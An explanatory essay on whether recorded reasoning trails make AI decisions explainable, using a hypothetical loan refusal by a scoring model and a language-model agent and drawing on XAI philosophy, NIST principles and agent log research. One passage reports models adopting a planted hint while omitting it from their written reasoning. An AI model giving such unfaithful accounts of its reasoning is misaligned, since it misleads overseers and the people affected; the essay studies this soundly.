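# Explainability of AI decisions: does a recorded reasoning trail let people understand a model?

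## What does it mean to call an AI decision explainable?

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out and understand why an AI system produced a particular output. It became a problem with machine learning. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand, so someone can usually trace an output back to a rule and ask its author about it. A machine-learning model gets its rules from data. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and nobody chooses any individual number for a reason. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make such models intelligible. Developers, vendors and regulators now use its vocabulary for very different things. They may call a system explainable because it keeps a log, because software attaches an explanation to each output, or because a language model writes out some reasoning before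 it answers.

### One loan, refused twice

A hypothetical borrower earns $38,000 a year, rents her home and has an old default on her credit file. In March she applies to a lender for $15,000. The lender's scoring model, a program that estimates the chance of default from the facts on the form, puts hers at 41 percent. The lender's cut-off is 36 percent, so it refuses her. When she applies again in October, the lender has replaced the scoring model with an agent, a language model with access to other software. The agent reads her payslips, queries the credit bureau's database, writes a page of reasoning and also refuses her. The lender stores what the agent read, its calls to other software (tool calls) and its reasoning.

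The applicant is made up, but lenders already use both kinds of system. According to the trade-press report *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), agents now handle document review, credit scoring and risk assessment on their own. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

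After the March refusal, the lender has a decision record, which stores the inputs, outputs, actions, settings and timestamps of one run. Here it contains the facts on the form, the 41 percent, the cut-off and the model version. The lender can also compute a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. A separate program calculates these numbers by running the model many times with changed inputs and comparing the results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) did this for a scoring model they had trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. Because applicants and loan officers don't read lists of signed numbers, Pratama and Tseng gave the four largest to a small language model and had it write two or three sentences explaining them. Both the attributions and the prose are post-hoc explanations, which means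 that a separate procedure or a further request to a model produces them after the output.

For a lender, asking a language model which facts mattered most to the score seems to be a poor substitute for computing attributions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) reports generally low agreement between the rankings that language models produced unaided and those computed from the credit model itself.

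The October refusal leaves a longer decision record, which includes every tool call and its result. It may also leave a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a language model generates before its final answer. The model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the answer depends partly on the trace. If someone at the lender asks the agent in November why it refused the applicant, the model generates a new justification, which played no part in the October decision.

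Whether the lender can store the trace depends on whose model it runs. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary of the reasoning written by a different model, though recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return it only on request. Customers always receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they can store and send back but cannot read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar policy, with summaries on request. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the raw text is available from gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. The lender in the example must be running an open model like these. Many real lenders would have a summary on file instead. A recorded reasoning trail consists of a decision record stored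 with either the raw trace or a summary.

### Four claims in one word

A lender that calls these refusals explainable could be claiming any of the following:

- The record is accurate: what the lender stored matches what happened.
- The explanation is faithful: it reflects what actually determined the output.
- A person understands why the system decided as it did.
- That person's trust in the system is warranted.

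Each can hold while the next one fails. Pratama and Tseng audited a case in which their language model had received four factors, each marked as raising or lowering the applicant's risk. The model's written explanation reversed the direction of three of them. A database would still store that explanation accurately. One case from a model of 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, doesn't show how often this happens, and a larger model might copy the directions correctly. But the factors it copied would still be uncertain, because the two attribution methods that Pratama and Tseng combined shared eight of their ten most important factors but agreed only weakly on the order.

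The agent's trace can leave out what influenced its decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to a question. The models usually adopted the suggestion but often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Suppose a branch employee had left a note in the woman's file recommending refusal. The agent could follow the note but write a page about her income. That page would be plausible, meaning it could convince a reader, and the lender's log would reproduce it word for word.

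Faithful explanations can also fail to inform. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States while owning a home and holding assets above the $100,000 limit, either of which bars admission. A language model explained the refusal by the assets alone. That explanation is true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because it still owned a home. Arunkumar collected explanations from 20 models and examined refusals with several independent grounds. In 37 percent of the 17,859 explanations that cited at least one true ground in full, the person would still be refused no matter how they changed the cited facts.

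Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every critical cause, so by their standard an explanation that omits half the grounds was never faithful. But a complete explanation can be hard to use. The full attribution for Pratama and Tseng's model has 17 numbers, expressed as shifts in probability or log-odds, and giving all 17 to the woman with the old default would not help her much.

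Suppose she does understand the decision. She knows that the model marked her down for asking for nearly 40 percent of her annual income, and she could predict what it would do with a smaller request. She still can't infer from this whether the model is good at identifying people who will default. Pratama and Tseng's model ranked borrowers well, but its predicted probabilities missed the accuracy standard they had set in advance. Someone who understood that model thoroughly would trust its percentages less. Conversely, an opaque model with a long, well-checked record of correct predictions can deserve trust from people who have no idea how it works. Researchers usually measure trust, a person's attitude to a system, by questionnaire. They distinguish it from reliance, which is what the person does with the system's advice.

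Published definitions cover different items on this list. Barez and colleagues use "explainability" to mean the feasibility of getting faithful explanations of a model, without reference to who reads them. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls a model explainable to a particular person when it comes with a method whose output puts that person in a position to understand the decision. A faithful trace full of banking jargon would make the agent explainable under Barez and colleagues' definition, but not explainable to the applicant under Fleisher's.

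Much published research does not separate the two questions, or addresses neither. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by what they claimed about it. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace accurately describing the model's internal computation. This count is an estimate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

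### Why models are opaque

Fleisher distinguishes three sources of opacity, following a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell. One is secrecy. A vendor may sell the lender a score but keep the formula a trade secret, and companies that host language models may similarly withhold the raw trace from paying customers. Another is lack of training, since most applicants can't read a table of regression coefficients as a statistician can.

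A model can also be too complex for the people who built it to understand. Pratama and Tseng's scoring model contains 1,650 decision trees and a neural network, with a second small network to combine the results. They can print every number in it, but they could not tell from the printout why the model gave one applicant 41 percent. Fleisher describes the same situation for large neural networks, whose developers know how each unit works, how the units connect and how training set the weights, but cannot tell what most units contribute to the result. Publishing the code removes secrecy, and plain writing helps readers who lack training, but neither makes the computation simpler.

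A lender could avoid much of this by choosing a model that people can read. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such models self-interpretable. A decision tree with six questions is self-interpretable because anyone can follow the woman's application through it to the refusal, so the model itself is the explanation. With a complex model, the lender needs a second tool to produce an explanation. LIME, one of the attribution methods that Pratama and Tseng used, generates variations on the application, collects the complex model's answers, and fits a surrogate model to them. The surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one for applications similar to hers, and people read it in place of the complex one. How accurately the surrogate describes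 the complex model is a separate question.

Researchers disagree about whether readable models must be less accurate than complex ones. Cynthia Rudin, whose work both Fleisher and the NIST report discuss, argues that for many uses they need not be, and that high-stakes decisions should be made with readable models. Pratama and Tseng find that lenders are unwilling to give up the accuracy of complex models, though their own results suggest that making an already complex model more complex improves accuracy only slightly. Of the 1,422 defaults in their test data, their elaborate combined model caught six more than a well-tuned random forest, a standard method built from many decision trees. Both models are too big to read, so the comparison neither supports nor weakens Rudin's argument.

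### Cause and justification

A loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may be asking what in the inputs and the model caused the refusal, or what reason justifies it. Fleisher calls the justification a normative explanation and holds that the lender owes it to the applicant.

In Fleisher's example, a lender tells an applicant that their income was too low, which indicates a risk of default. This is an acceptable justification, but it succeeds only if low income did drive the decision and the applicant can understand it. A justification therefore depends on a true account of what caused the decision, and that account may reveal a cause that cannot be justified. For example, an attribution might show that the applicant's sex lowered the score, which the lender could not defend.

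Reasoning traces blur the line between justifying a decision and explaining what produced it more than attributions do. Attributions are a column of signed numbers, which does not look like an argument, whereas a language model writes sentences that a careful loan officer would put in a memo, such as that the requested amount is high relative to income and there is a previous default. Those are good reasons for a refusal, but their quality is no evidence of whether they produced this one.

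### NIST's four principles

A 2021 report from NIST, the US government's measurement agency, proposes four principles for systems that are intended or required to be explainable. The first, Explanation, is that the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The second, Meaningful, is that the intended recipients can understand what it gives them. The third, Explanation Accuracy, is that the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process. The fourth, Knowledge Limits, is that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence is high enough.

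Phillips and colleagues state that the Explanation principle alone sets no standard of quality, so a system can satisfy it with an explanation that is wrong or that nobody can follow. The lender's log therefore meets this principle, one of the four. A clear but false letter to the applicant could meet both Explanation and Meaningful, which is why accuracy has its own principle. The report distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so a system can give a false explanation for a correct refusal or a true one for a mistaken refusal.

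The principles can conflict. NIST gives the example of "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", a message that everyone understands but that leaves out why forecasters issued it. An explanation that followed the agent's processing in detail would include the reasons but be harder to understand. Phillips and colleagues accept such trade-offs and say the right balance depends on the audience and purpose. They also concede that researchers were still working out how to measure whether an explanation is understandable or accurate, so the principles are more useful as a checklist than as a test.

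### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The applicant wants to know what to change or whether she has grounds to contest the refusal, and in most jurisdictions she has some legal right to be told why she was refused. A counterfactual, which states what the output would have been if something had been different, may be the most useful explanation for her. For example, if she had requested $11,000, the score would have fallen below the cut-off. She can act on that without learning anything else about the model.

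A loan officer who can overrule the system only needs to decide whether to follow it in a given case. To decide, the officer needs evidence that would look different if the system had made a mistake, and a page of fluent reasoning may look the same whether or not it had.

Developers want explanations that help them find faults. Fleisher describes a demonstration in which LIME showed that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation was rough and covered only single images, but it was enough to show that the classifier would fail on other photographs. A lender's developers might discover in the same way that their model relies on a coincidental pattern in the training data.

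The lender's interest partly conflicts with all of these. Phillips and colleagues point out that several explanations together can reveal proprietary details of a system that a single explanation would not. This gives a lender a motive to keep each letter short.

Auditors make the broadest demand. A lending-software executive in PYMNTS's housing report expects them to say "Show me that this is sound", and the report's answer is an unalterable log of every action. Such a log would let an auditor confirm that the October agent queried the right credit file and applied the current cut-off. But to judge whether the lender's decisions are sound, the auditor would need thousands of them and the outcomes of the loans the lender made, which no single applicant's file contains.

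## What does it take to understand a model?

The woman in the loan example knows from the lender's letter that the lender refused her. Suppose the letter also says it did so because she asked for too much money relative to her income. If that is true and she has good reason to believe it, she also knows why the lender refused her. Many philosophers would say she still doesn't understand why.

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), illustrates the gap with someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. He knows the cause but has never thought about how it works, and he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. The applicant is in a similar position if she can't say whether the lender would have approved $11,000, or whether her old default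 would have ruled out any loan at all. Kareem Khalifa doesn't accept the distinction. He argues that understanding is knowledge of explanations, and on his view the applicant only needs to know more of the explanation.

Understanding a model as a whole, which philosophers call objectual understanding, means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Páez argues that understanding a single decision is a local part of this, not a separate kind of understanding. For example, a loan applicant needs some idea of how the model combines income, loan size and past defaults to answer "what if" questions about her own file. If Páez is right, an explanation confined to one decision will do little to help a reader who knows nothing else about the model.

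### Function and mechanism

Psychologists also distinguish functional understanding, or knowing what something is for, from mechanistic understanding, or knowing how it works. In Páez's example, an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her, and also because a circuit has connected the buzzer to the power source. Similarly, a person can know that the small network in Pratama and Tseng's credit model is there to combine the other components' results without knowing how it weighs them.

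For an opaque model, Páez extends the functional side to include the model's overall purpose and the relation between its inputs and its decisions. Feature attributions and counterfactuals mostly provide this functional understanding. People find functional reasoning easier and often prefer it, but he thinks explainable AI should aim higher. He writes that settling for functional understanding means trusting the model "as one trusts a reliable oracle", and he gives two main reasons against doing so. A model that was accurate on past data may have picked up patterns that won't hold in future data. And if a decision causes harm, knowing that the model was usually right before isn't enough to assign responsibility.

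Having all the mechanical details isn't enough to understand a model either. Developers already have them for neural networks, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that it isn't obvious how to use them to predict and control what a network does.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

One approach is to ask what a person who understands a system can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues propose this in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2024), after finding that philosophers, psychologists and education researchers already identify understanding largely through abilities. They sort the abilities that matter for AI systems into six clusters. Their running example is a hiring system, but the clusters also apply to the loan case.

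| Ability | What it involves | A task in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Knowing what a piece of information refers to | The applicant reads "41 percent" as her estimated chance of default, not as a mark out of 100 |
| Assessing | Judging when an output is inadequate or too likely to be | A loan officer notices that the model has counted a default belonging to someone else with the same name |
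| Predicting | Estimating the output for a given input | A broker says whether the model would approve the same woman for $11,000 |
| Intervening | Changing the inputs or the system to reach a goal | The applicant changes the amount and length of the loan so that the model approves it |
| Explaining | Stating the causes of an output, or how components work together | A loan officer describes which facts pushed the score above 36 percent and how they combined |
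| Designing | Specifying the components of a system and how they fit together | A developer specifies a new scoring model that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness |

Predicting means working out what the model will decide about an application, and intervening means working out what changes would produce the decision someone wants. Speith and colleagues note that prediction doesn't require causal knowledge. A broker who has seen hundreds of decisions could predict the next one from experience. Intervening usually takes more, because a person has to know which inputs to change. Designing a model requires specifying how it turns inputs into outputs, so training a neural network doesn't qualify, since the people who train one never specify this.

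The clusters run roughly from easy to hard, but a person can have a harder ability without an easier one. A developer with no experience in lending might be able to explain exactly how the model reached 41 percent without knowing whether that was a sensible estimate. Experiments have also found one ability without another. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* describes a 2021 study in which van der Waa and colleagues gave people different explanations of a system's advice. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor that had decided the advice, but not predict the advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations alone helped with neither. A study that measures only one ability therefore can't support a claim about understanding in general.

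Speith and colleagues do not think everyone should reach the top of the list. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess whether a protected attribute, such as race or sex, influenced the decision to refuse her credit. If she wants to reapply, she needs to intervene on the inputs. An auditor needs to assess the statistics of many decisions and predict whether the system will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness. Neither the applicant nor the auditor needs to be able to build a credit model.

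The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people's abilities are probably a result of a model's interpretability, not what makes it interpretable. Speith and colleagues note a similar objection to their account of understanding, since a person might understand a model but lack the words to explain it. They accept that the account may not capture the whole concept, and defend it as a tool for research. Krishnan also suggests dropping "explainability" and "understanding" altogether and working directly on fairness, safety and the other things people want from them. This has some force, since a lender could find discrimination by comparing approval rates without anyone understanding a single decision. Speith and colleagues would reply that somebody still has to be able to read and judge those rates, an ability they count as a form of understanding. They add that different goals depend on the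 same few abilities, so these are worth studying in their own right.

### The grasp-ability test

Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, had already proposed a way to check for understanding. Kim calls an explanation good to the extent that its audience can understand "x because y", and sets three conditions:

- The person can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
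- The explanation is reasonably accurate, though it need not be strictly true.
- The person does not get the answers right by luck.

The accuracy condition rules out explanations that work only by persuasion. Kim points out that if the only aim were to get doctors to trust a diagnostic system, an explanation that hypnotized them would be enough.

Kim applies the test to a hypothetical mortgage. A bank's AI system refuses a Black applicant, who suspects discrimination. The bank submits ten fake applications with equal qualifications, five from white applicants and five from Black applicants. The system approves all five white applicants but only two of the Black ones. The bank then investigates and finds that the system had linked African American names to poor zip codes, and poverty to lower repayment. It gives the applicant this finding as its explanation. To test whether the explanation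 worked, someone asks the applicant what would have happened if their name had sounded more white. If it did work, the applicant should confidently answer that approval would have been more likely.

That question has two possible answers, so someone guessing would be right half the time. Kim therefore wants several questions or variations on the same one. Someone who guessed independently on five such questions would get them all right about one time in 32. Kim also suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field. Kim reports no trial of the test on people.

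In the mortgage example, the applicant could answer correctly from the ten fake applications alone, without having heard anything about names and zip codes. Asking more questions would not fix this. Kim holds that grasping an explanation requires some conception of the underlying mechanism, and treats correct answers as evidence that the person has one, but a person could answer correctly without it.

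### The clerk with the lookup table

Imagine a clerk at the lender has a table of the scoring model's output for every possible application. No one could make such a table. For a model with 17 inputs, even if each could take only ten values, it would have 10<sup>17</sup> rows, and reading one row a second would take more than three billion years. But suppose the clerk has the table and can find any row at once. He can then predict every decision perfectly, without relying on luck. If the applicant asks about $11,000, he looks up that row. He can also search for the largest loan the model would have approved for her, or check whether changing an applicant's sex and nothing else ever changes the result.

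Philosophers who require a grasp of mechanism would deny that the clerk understands the model. Páez holds that real counterfactual reasoning rests on knowledge of how a model works. He objects that people who change inputs and watch the outputs are generalizing from very few cases. The clerk has all the cases, so he escapes that objection, but Páez's others still apply. The clerk can't tell from the table whether the model's patterns will hold for next year's borrowers. If the model approves a disastrous loan, he can confirm the approval but can't say what in the model went wrong.

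In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez quotes an older argument about generality from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who wrote that scientific laws are more than "conveniently telescoped summaries" of particular cases and that such summaries lack explanatory force. This argument also counts against the table, which isn't even a summary. Kim's test would probably exclude the clerk too, despite his perfect answers, because its accuracy condition requires an explanation to correspond to the AI's internal workings, and the table contains nothing about them.

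Other philosophers would credit the clerk with more understanding. Petri Ylikoski, whom Páez also quotes, calls understanding "a behavioral concept". People judge understanding by performance, and the ability behind it can have any basis as long as the performance is correct. Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski define understanding as the ability to draw correct "what if" inferences. By this standard the clerk seems to understand the model's behavior very well, regardless of what he knows about its internal workings.

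It is less clear that looking up a row counts as drawing an inference. Speith and colleagues don't think prediction requires knowing the mechanism, but they describe predicting as mentally simulating how inputs lead to outputs. They also deny that a person who parrots an explanation is really explaining. The clerk simulates nothing, and without the table he would know no more about the model than the applicant does. This is a reason to deny that he understands the model, even on an abilities view. A clerk who had memorized every row would be harder to judge.

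A colleague of the clerk who studies the table for a month might notice that nearly all refusals involve either a recent default or a loan above a third of the applicant's income. She would make mistakes that the clerk never makes, but she could apply what she noticed to an application she has never seen and tell an applicant something useful in one sentence. Neither of them knows anything about the model's internal workings, so the difference must be that she grasps how the inputs affect the result.

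Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, comes close to this position. He argues that very simple surrogate models, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, can give people without technical training a real understanding of an opaque model. These surrogates show which features matter most and how they affect the output, but nothing about the underlying algorithm. He measures understanding by what people can do with the system and what they can infer about it. This is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement that people know the model's mechanism. That requirement is still reasonable for some tasks, because nobody can repair a model or trace a fault to one of its components from a table or a rule of thumb.

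### Does understanding need true explanations?

The colleague's rule is false if taken literally, because the model contains no threshold at a third of income and will sometimes approve a larger loan. Philosophers use the term factivity for the requirement that an explanation, or the understanding someone gets from it, be based on truths.

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation must be entirely true to provide understanding. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. He clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez responds with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. The distances on a subway map are also wrong, but its lines, stations and interchanges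 have to be right. Some philosophers take a middle position, that only the central claims must be true. That would explain why the man and the engineer differ, since vandalism is the man's whole explanation, while the error in Newtonian physics makes no practical difference for a bridge.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe the dilemma that factivity creates for machine learning. Many deep neural networks are so complicated that people can understand them only through idealizations, which are deliberate falsehoods. An explanation of such a network is then either too complicated to use or false, and it is puzzling how a false explanation could help. Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that a completely correct explanation would duplicate the original model, so all explanations of complex models "must be wrong".

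Rudin's argument is too quick to treat an incomplete explanation as a wrong one. "Your old default raised your estimated risk" can be true of one applicant while leaving out nearly everything about the model. But as Páez explains, the effect of changing one input to a neural network depends on the values of all the others, so a statement that is true of one application may be false of the next. The dilemma therefore doesn't apply to every explanation of a single decision, but it does apply to a brief account of the whole model.

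Beisbart and Räz suggest requiring explanations to be true but holding understanding to a weaker standard. People would then have to wait for real explanations of large networks, if these ever come, but could meanwhile get a moderate understanding from simplified models. Khalifa cannot accept this, because he takes understanding to be knowledge of an explanation. Those who think simplified models help disagree about what the falsehoods in them contribute. Catherine Elgin holds that people can understand something through a model that is literally false. Insa Lawler replies that the falsehoods only help people reach understanding and are not part of it.

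Jonathan Kvanvig's answer is the most practical. A person can use a false model without believing anything false, if they know where it goes wrong. Suppose a check finds that the colleague's rule and the credit model agree on 92 applications out of 100, with most of the disagreements among high earners. She would be wrong to believe that the model applies her rule, but she can correctly believe that its decisions usually match her rule, except for high earners, and still make nearly all the same predictions. This works only if someone has measured the agreement and told her where the two disagree. Páez requires openness about such limits for any simplified model that people use to interpret another.

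How much an error matters also depends on where it falls. The woman's score was five points above the cut-off. A rule that misdescribes how the model treats millionaires would do her no harm, but one that is unreliable near the cut-off could lead to another refusal. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) and Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* use related reasoning to defend post-hoc explanations as useful simplifications.

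### The feeling of understanding

A person can feel that they understand a model without having gained any of these abilities. Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) that how well people feel they understand something often differs from how well they actually do, and that this may be true of scientists too.

The main evidence comes from experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their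 ratings fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students to rate how well they understood how 41 devices work, including a stapler, a desk fan and a car. About half saw photographs of whole devices, and the rest saw the same devices opened up or taken apart. The first group's average rating was 5.37 out of 7, and the second group's was 4.22. Ratings were lower with the parts visible for every device except the spray bottle, where they were almost the same. The students did not have to show what they knew,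 so we can't tell which group judged itself more accurately. But the choice of photograph changed the average rating by more than a point without teaching the students how the devices work.

Mistaking function for mechanism can't be the only cause of the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for natural phenomena such as tides and earthquakes, which have no function. Meyers and colleagues (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, 2023) report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Some of the drop in people's ratings of their own understanding may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

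Other findings apply more directly to people who read machine-supplied explanations. Zemla and Corral review studies in which people thought they understood something better because scientists understood it, or because they could look it up on the internet. In another study, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy answers from search engines and AI may strengthen the illusion, especially when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

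Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online crowd workers, none of them technical specialists. Participants used a spreadsheet-like interface that showed feature attributions for individual predictions, calculated by a common method called SHAP. From these single cases, they had to work out how the model behaved in general. Their ratings of their own understanding fell once the researchers examined it. They had started out overconfident, but they may still have learned something from the attributions.

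### Measuring what an explanation adds

Comparing what people can do before and after seeing an explanation is a better way to measure understanding than relying on ratings, which are a poor guide, or testing people only afterwards. A test given only afterwards can mislead because people may already know some of the answers. For example, a loan officer who has never seen the scoring model will guess that low income and past defaults count against an applicant, and will often be right.

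Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's decisions requires comparing their predictions with those they made before seeing it, or with those of a similar group who got no explanation. Suppose loan officers correctly predict the model's decision on 70 of 100 new applications without attributions, and on 71 with attributions as the explanation. The attributions have barely improved their predictions, even if every officer says they were enlightening. The applications have to be new because anyone can repeat a decision they have just read about.

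When the ability being tested is prediction, this measures simulatability, and researchers have also applied it to the reasoning traces of language models. But an explanation can also help people do other things. The applicant may learn that the model would approve $11,000 over a longer term and still be unable to predict its decision on anyone else. She now knows one way to change the decision on her own application, which may be all she wanted. An officer who has to decide whether to overrule the model needs to get better at spotting its mistakes, and only a test that includes mistakes can show whether the explanation helps with that.

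## What does a record of inputs, outputs and steps leave unexplained?

With a good decision record, an investigator can find out nearly everything that happened in October, when the lender's agent refused the woman's second application. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what companies should keep so that investigators can trace the causes of harm involving agents. They want the inputs and outputs of every component, including the software around the language model, and details of its configuration and tools. With human approvals added, the lender's file would look like this:

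| Item | What the October file holds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The lender's standing instructions and the application | What did the lender ask for? |
| Retrieved documents | The payslips and credit file, as the agent received them | With which data? |
| Model version | The exact versions of the model and the surrounding software | Which system decided? |
| Sampling settings | The settings that control random choice | How much room was there for chance? |
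| Tool calls | Each query to the credit bureau and the reply | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Output | The refusal and the letter | What did it decide? |
| Approvals | The loan officer who signed off | Who let the decision take effect? |
| Timestamps | The time of each step | When? |

The record is enough to explain many mistakes. If the agent read the wrong person's credit file, an auditor can see the error in the retrieved documents and tell from the approvals which officer missed it. Ezell and colleagues also use records to choose between possible causes. A wrong refusal might come from a badly worded instruction, an outdated credit file, or the agent's misreading of a correct one.

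Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that many companies store only what they sent to an AI service and what came back. They often have no record of the thresholds, the documents the system retrieved, the full prompt or the model version.

### The argument from counterfactuals

Suppose the October file is complete and accurate. One can still argue that nobody could learn from it alone why the agent refused:

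1. To understand why the agent refused, a person must know something about what it would have done if the application had been different.
2. The record holds only what did happen.
3. What did happen does not settle what would have happened otherwise.
4. So nobody can understand from the record alone why the agent refused.

Kim's test and Páez's account of understanding both support the requirement in step 1. Step 2 needs a qualification, because a record can contain a rule covering cases that never arose. If the March file includes the instruction "refuse any score above 36 percent", anyone can tell that a score of 35 would have led to approval. But to show how a smaller loan would have changed the score, the file would have to include the scoring model, and nobody can work out the answer by reading its 1,650 decision trees. The October agent has no written rule for weighing a payslip against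 an old default.

Step 3 is clearly true of a single decision, but less obviously true of a long log, because a reader can compare the cases in it and look for the rule behind them.

### Two rules that fit the same log

Suppose a lender has logged four decisions, with income and debt in thousands of dollars. The last row is a hypothetical application, identical to the first except that the applicant lives in postcode B.

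| Income | Debt | Postcode | Decision | "Refuse if debt exceeds half of income" | "Refuse postcode A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | A | Refused | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50 | 10 | B | Approved | Approve | Approve |
| 40 | 30 | A | Refused | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60 | 20 | B | Approved | Approve | Approve |
| 30 | 20 | B | None | Refuse | Approve |

Both rules fit every logged decision but give different results for the last row. The difference matters to the first applicant, who could get approval by paying the debt down to 15 under the debt rule but not under the postcode rule. If the postcode rule is right, the lender might also be discriminating unlawfully.

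The lender can't be looking only at the amount of debt, because the log shows that it refused one applicant who owed 20 and approved another who owed the same. But many other rules fit the log, such as refusing incomes below 45, or refusing people in postcode A only if they also have heavy debts. Even the "half" in the debt rule is a guess, since any limit between a third and two thirds of income would fit.

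More cases would distinguish the two rules only if the rules predicted different decisions for some of them. A thousand more applicants would not help if everyone in A had heavy debts and everyone in B had light ones. Two applications that differed only in postcode and got different decisions would show that postcode mattered, as long as the log contained everything the model used and chance played no part. A log could include such a pair by luck, but this is unlikely with 17 inputs, and an agent that reads pages of payslips and letters will almost never see two files that match in all but one respect.

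Researchers face the same problem when they try to find the step at which an agent went wrong. *DoVer* (2025) describes a common definition of that step as one where the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly. Leading language models of the time, given only the logs, identified the step correctly in less than 10 percent of cases. Refinements to the procedure raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6 to 24 percent. Current models may do much better, but they would still have to infer from the log whether a different action would have made the run succeed.

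### Rerunning the decision

A defender of logging can accept all this and reply that a good record makes the missing experiment possible. If the lender has kept the model and the inputs, an investigator can resubmit the first application with postcode B. An approval would show that postcode mattered for this applicant and would eliminate the debt and income rules. A refusal would eliminate the simple postcode rule. The investigator could then test the other two rules by submitting an application with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, still in B, which would be approved under the debt rule but refused under the income rule.

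Several research tools test how a step affects the outcome by changing or redoing it. DoVer changes a suspect message or plan and reruns the agent from that point. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the model redo a single step and measures how much the range of final outcomes shifts. It checks the method on artificial cases where the cause was already known. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that such interventions are still fairly rare and that most methods infer responsibility from the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues against relying on the original run alone.

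This reply seems right about what a detailed record is for, but it doesn't refute the argument. The record only supplies the starting point for a rerun, and the investigator learns from the rerun why the applicant was unsuccessful. A lender that wants to be able to explain its decisions therefore has to preserve the means of rerunning them.

### What can prevent a rerun

The model that made a decision may no longer exist. Jankov and Piernot note that providers update or replace hosted models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. A lender that runs an open model can keep its own copy, but one that rents a model depends on the provider for access to the old version. Rerunning a loan application on a successor would only show how the successor behaves.

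Chance is a smaller obstacle. At each step, a language model scores every possible next piece of text, called a token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the top-scoring one. These picks use random numbers, which an investigator can reproduce from a stored starting value called the seed.

Identical requests often get different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

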